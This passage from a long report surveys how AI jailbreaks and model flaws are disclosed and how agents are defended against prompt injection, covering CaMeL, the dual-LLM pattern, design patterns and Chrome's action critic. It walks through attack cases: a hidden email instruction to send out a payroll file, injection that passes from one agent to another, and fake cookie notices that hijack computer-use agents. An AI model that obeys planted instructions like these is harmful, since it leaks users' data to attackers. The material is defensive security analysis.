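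CSET would keep the existing vulnerability disclosure system but adapt it. Because vendors may be unable to fix a model, CSET wants disclosures to also reach users and their security teams, who can then decide whether to rely on the model for a given task. It also wants people who find vulnerabilities to supply working attacks more often, since trying an attack may be the only way to tell whether a customized model is vulnerable.

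Cattell and colleagues want a parallel scheme for "flaws", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The definition includes bias and other failures that involve no attacker. Each developer would publish a document stating what its model is for and which weaknesses the developer doesn't plan to fix. If the developer rejected a report, the person who submitted it could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer wouldn't show that person.

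The scheme directly addresses the missing specification, but the developer writes the document the panel would judge it by, so a company could avoid most complaints by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by including widespread uses of a general-purpose model in the scheme's scope, even if its developer never planned for them.

Bieringer and colleagues go further and say that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". They want an independent body to oversee reporting on AI security. To work around trade secrets, they also propose that the finder or vendor demonstrate the cause of a flaw on a public model so that other companies can test their own models. This depends on finding the right cause, which they admit may be impossible.

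The old system's procedures for notifying several vendors and agreeing on a date don't depend on the kind of flaw, so "doomed" seems too strong. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, which combines both approaches and is meant to send one report about any general-purpose AI system to everyone who needs it. Ghosh also co-wrote the proposal for a separate flaw scheme, yet FLARE-AI feeds reports into the established process at CERT. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT will be able to issue CVE numbers and notify all affected vendors. At its release in July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

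A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) published the most detailed plan for disclosing jailbreaks, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that both companies' bounty programmes require broad NDAs. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

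They ask developers to write NDAs now that let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and that let them inform governments and other affected developers. Developers should also publish their grading rubrics, keep programmes open all year for many kinds of harm, and regularly share jailbreak data with one another. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics on how long fixes take. It would be modelled on CERT's coordination centre, which has done similar work for software since 1988.

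Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right about different jailbreaks. Even a flaw that takes a year to fix is worth knowing about, so Google's argument is better against promising quick patches than against accepting reports.

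Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies ignore reports because they fear lawsuits, since a written warning could help prove negligence. They show that companies worry about liability, but not that this worry is why any particular report was ignored. Their proposed clearinghouse also has risks. It would hold working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal, and the companies it grades would pay for its bounties.

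### Whether to publish jailbreaks

Publishing a vulnerability puts pressure on a company that is reluctant to act. It also warns customers and governments, and lets other developers check their own models. Under a permanent NDA, the company alone decides whether anyone else learns how serious the problem was or how long it lasted. Strict secrecy may also drive finders away from official programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one potential participant in OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks who balked at signing an NDA, and say that many jailbreakers simply post their findings on X.

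The case against publication is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. An attacker who reads about the image viewer's bug still has to build a malicious file, but a published jailbreak prompt may work as soon as someone pastes it in. Jailbreaks may also take longer to fix, and the same prompt may work on other companies' models. Old techniques remain useful, as FAR.AI's mostly public building blocks and the UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute jailbreak showed. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this danger by giving jailbreaks that are already public the full score for how easily attackers could find them.

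Much of the disagreement over disclosure disappears if researchers report that a model failed, how badly, and when the developer fixed it, but withhold the prompt that caused the failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to allow such reports while keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret. They praise Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which requires no NDA, allows publication once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic, and lets the finder tell other vendors. However, outsiders who can't see the prompt can't check whether the fix works.

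Waiting 90 days before publishing an attack prompt does little to protect open-weight models, because copies already downloaded will be just as vulnerable afterward. Keeping the prompt secret protects those copies only until someone else finds it.

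## Designing systems that tolerate a fooled model

Vendors often can't repair a flaw in a model quickly or completely, so the software around the model has to limit what an attacker gains by fooling it. Engineers treat other unreliable components the same way, assuming they will fail and restricting the damage they can do. In an AI agent, a planted instruction may still mislead the model, but it shouldn't be able to make the agent send a secret file to a stranger.

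### Why databases could be fixed

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by inserting the name a visitor types into a prewritten SQL command. A visitor can type text that ends the name early and adds another command, which the database will run.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out what to do. The program then sends the name, which the database only compares with the names on file. Even if the name contains a valid SQL command, the database never runs it.

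This fix doesn't work for language models, which process everything as a single stream of tokens and have no placeholder for an email. David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Suppose an office's print service can read every file. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file can get a copy by asking the service to print it. Programmers can prevent this by making the service check the employee's permissions first.

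A language model can't reliably make that check, because it may mistake an instruction in an email for one from its user. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and the impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

### What one hidden instruction achieves

Suppose an employee's AI assistant can read email and open and send files. The employee tells it to read a supplier's latest email and send back the file the supplier wants. The email contains a request for a delivery schedule and a hidden instruction to send the payroll file to an unfamiliar address.

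An assistant with full privileges may send both files. Only the model's learned tendency to ignore such instructions would prevent this. David C suggests judging the danger by imagining that the attacker can use the assistant's tools directly, which here would mean full access to the employee's files and mailbox.

Least privilege, a long-standing security principle, gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. David C recommends a strict version, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model has no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. The supplier can't open the employee's files or send email from the employee's account, so the assistant can't either while it reads the supplier's message. At worst, the hidden instruction makes the assistant report that the supplier wants the payroll file. But the assistant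 can no longer finish the job alone, so the employee has to choose and send the file.

A design that fixes the plan in advance keeps more of the automation. The main model sees the employee's request but not the email, and writes a list of steps:

1. Fetch the supplier's latest email.
2. Have a second model, which has no tools, extract the name of the requested file.
3. Open the file with that name.
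4. Send it to the supplier's address in the employee's address book.

Ordinary software carries out the steps. The hidden instruction can't add another message to the plan, because the model that chose the steps never reads the email. But the instruction can make the second model return the name of the payroll file, and the software will then send that file to the supplier. If the plan also took the address from the email, the attacker could choose the recipient too.

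### How CaMeL tracks data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the split between a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that reads. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out that an attacker can still change the file or the address under this split. In March 2025 they published a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to prevent this.

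*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When the program needs a fact from an email, it calls the quarantined model, which must return the answer in a set format, such as an email address.

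The interpreter also gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so a file name extracted from the supplier's email counts as untrusted. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy allows the assistant to email a file only to people who may read it, the interpreter will block an email that would send the payroll file to the supplier, or ask the employee to approve it.

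*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means that the agent can follow only the paths in a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. An email can influence which existing path the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call. Certificates for inputs cover only limited changes to the input, whereas this guarantee covers any text an attacker could write, because it restricts what the text can cause.

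The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, a program might change a setting only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the setting stays the same, and the interpreter may still treat it as trusted even though the email decided its value.

### The cost in completed tasks

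Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in many of the tests described earlier. That describes its security fairly, but not its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks, and compared it with Progent and the paper's own system.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Successful attacks |
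|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 56.6% | 4 of 629 |
| Progent | 60.8% | 53.6% | 24 of 629 |

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran five undefended models on the same 97 tasks. The models completed between 22.7% and 88.7% of them, with an average of 71.0%. Because completion rates vary so much between models, the difference between these results and CaMeL's 29.9% is only a rough measure of how much the defence reduces task completion. The attacks came from a fixed set, so adaptive attackers might well succeed more often against the two less strict systems. They might also find ways to manipulate data in CaMeL, but better wording wouldn't let them add steps to its program.

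Some of the task failures are avoidable. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before receiving that output, so it needs a description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. Other tasks fail because the need for another step becomes clear only after the agent reads something, when it's too late to change the program.

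Strict policies also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, and CaMeL completed 37.5% of them with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. The paper's own design, with its protections on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

The loss in task success may shrink as models improve. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

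### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't always protect a system in which agents give one another work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent correctly handled the summary as untrusted data, but then included it in a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

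The researchers prove that any system whose agents can pass on what they read has this weakness: some request will let untrusted text change the system's plan. In their remedy, which closely resembles a parameterised query, one agent sends another a trusted instruction with placeholders and passes the untrusted values separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the new protocol. These were also fixed attacks, and they never worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the undefended average probably understates the danger.

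### What each design gives up

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend narrower agents and describe six patterns for building them.

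| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from ready-made actions and never sees the results | Requests outside the list, and interpreting results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its actions before reading untrusted text | Changing course after reading something |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that can't be split up by document |
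| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through placeholders | Planning based on what the text contains |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program in advance, as in CaMeL | Any step the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes the final answer | Details in the prompt that would have improved the answer |

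The map-reduce pattern restricts attackers more than a fixed plan does. Suppose an agent has to collect a month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it can't make the agent search for other files.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make email assistants only slightly less useful in most cases, because the text of an email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. The AgentDojo results suggest that the loss of usefulness can be substantial in practice, at least with CaMeL's version of a fixed plan.

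Asking the user to confirm each action avoids some of these restrictions but has its own weaknesses. Reviewing a draft is fairly easy on a computer screen but much harder through a voice interface. Even a careful user could approve a reply in which an attacker has hidden confidential data as invisible characters. Willison also worries that people who get too many requests may tire of them and start approving them all.

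### A proof for actions and a measurement for text

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) separates the properties of a design that can be proved from those that can only be tested. Its system gives each input a trust level based on the channel it came through: the operator's instructions, the user's request, stored documents or the web. Anything produced from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels. Ordinary code, not the model, uses these levels to decide which task to run and whether to allow an action.

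A check of 8,729 input combinations found none in which a low-trust input could change the task or authorize an action, and a proof extends this result to inputs combined any number of times. The guarantee assumes the code is sound and the operator has labelled the channels correctly, but it doesn't require the model to behave well.

The system also tries to stop planted instructions from affecting the text of its answers. The model first rewrites untrusted material as plain statements without commands, then answers from the rewritten version. With Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model, this raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94%, while the quality score on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%. Adaptive attackers reduced resistance to 87%, but that figure comes from only 30 scenarios and the difference could be due to chance.

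The adaptive attackers tried 12 times to trigger an action and failed each time. Twelve failures alone would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22%, so confidence in this boundary comes almost entirely from the proof. The text defence has no such proof. In one case where it failed, the model followed an instruction in the planted text and wrote a haiku instead of summarizing the relationship between two characters. The haiku was harmless, but an attacker who can change the form of an answer might also be able to insert a false claim.

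### Managing risk without a robust model

The idea of using protections outside the model to limit damage also applies to classifiers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies should look for other protections before adopting a robust model. They base this partly on a simple calculation of when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy.

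Let $A$ be an ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks and $z$ the accuracy a robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks don't raise the robust model's error rate, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then do equally well when

$$(1-p)(1-A)+p = 1-A+z$$

which simplifies to $z=pA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 points, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. By the same formula, the average loss of 5.9 points among the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks would pay off only if about 6% of inputs were attacks. The real threshold would be higher, because those networks still fail on many attacked images and cost more to train.

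The conclusion changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. When each successful attack costs $k$ times as much, the break-even loss becomes

$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

If $k$ is 100 in the same example, a robust model is worth having even if its accuracy drops to about 47%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return the money. The case against robust models therefore depends on having other ways to keep attacks rare or the losses from them small.

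Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. The office could have required people to register in person and issued them cryptographic keys, which would have protected it even if the face recognition could still be fooled. Companies can also restrict who may query a model, retrain it regularly so that attacks stop working, or have people check a random sample of its decisions.

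These measures help less when attackers have their own copy of the system. Anyone could install Cylance's malware detector and study it, for example, and Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable defences in such cases. They also recommend it for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They expect attacks on models to become more attractive as ordinary security improves, so everyone else should at least include robustness in their long-term plans.

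### Damage that a fixed plan allows

Designs that control an agent's actions don't make its answers true. If an email falsely says that a supplier's bank details have changed, the agent may include the new details in its summary, and an employee who reads it may pay the wrong account. These designs also do little to prevent jailbreaks. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it won't stop a user who asks how to make a weapon.

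An attacker can also misuse actions that the policy permits. If the supplier is allowed to see several contracts, a hidden instruction can make the assistant send the wrong one. Policies that could prevent this are easiest to write for actions with a clear meaning, such as sending a particular file to a particular person. They are much harder to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the same click might close a window, delete a file or open a malicious site.

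*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and shows how an attacker can exploit this ambiguity. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices. The attacker places a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and when the agent clicks on it, the attacker's site opens. The agent has followed its plan exactly, so control-flow integrity doesn't prevent the attack. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check each click, but neither check guarantees protection.

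Planning everything in advance is also harder when an agent works through a screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that the agent never used. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer tasks.

*Secure-CUA* (2026) largely avoids this loss by writing a new short plan at each step. It commits to an action before reading untrusted content, which can then influence the action only in explicitly permitted ways. On 400 web tasks with three leading models, it completed 53.55%, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for a version of CaMeL adapted to the same tasks.

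### What has reached products

Google has put part of this approach into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a second model that approves or rejects each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page. Google says CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern partly inspired it.

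The protection is weaker than CaMeL's because the model that plans the agent's actions still reads web pages. A planted instruction can therefore change the plan, leaving the critic to block the harmful action. The critic is also a language model, so it may approve a harmful action that appears to serve the user's goal. Google Cloud, which describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature, is therefore too confident when it says that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly".

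Chrome's firmer protections are in ordinary code. One check lets the agent open a web address written by the model only if the address is known and public. This makes it harder to smuggle data out in an address, as the EchoLeak attack did. Another check requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites. Google also designed a system that separates the sites an agent may read from the sites where it may act, but the first release used a simpler version without a separate read-only list.

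Other browsers differ widely in how much they restrict their agents. A rule called the same-origin policy normally prevents one website from reading another's data. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven products, found that a malicious site could use a fooled agent to get around this rule in the least restrictive ones. The researchers demonstrated a full attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

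Stricter designs have been slow to spread. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by the security company Sophos that was online by May 2026, reports that no mainstream software framework for running agents had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern.
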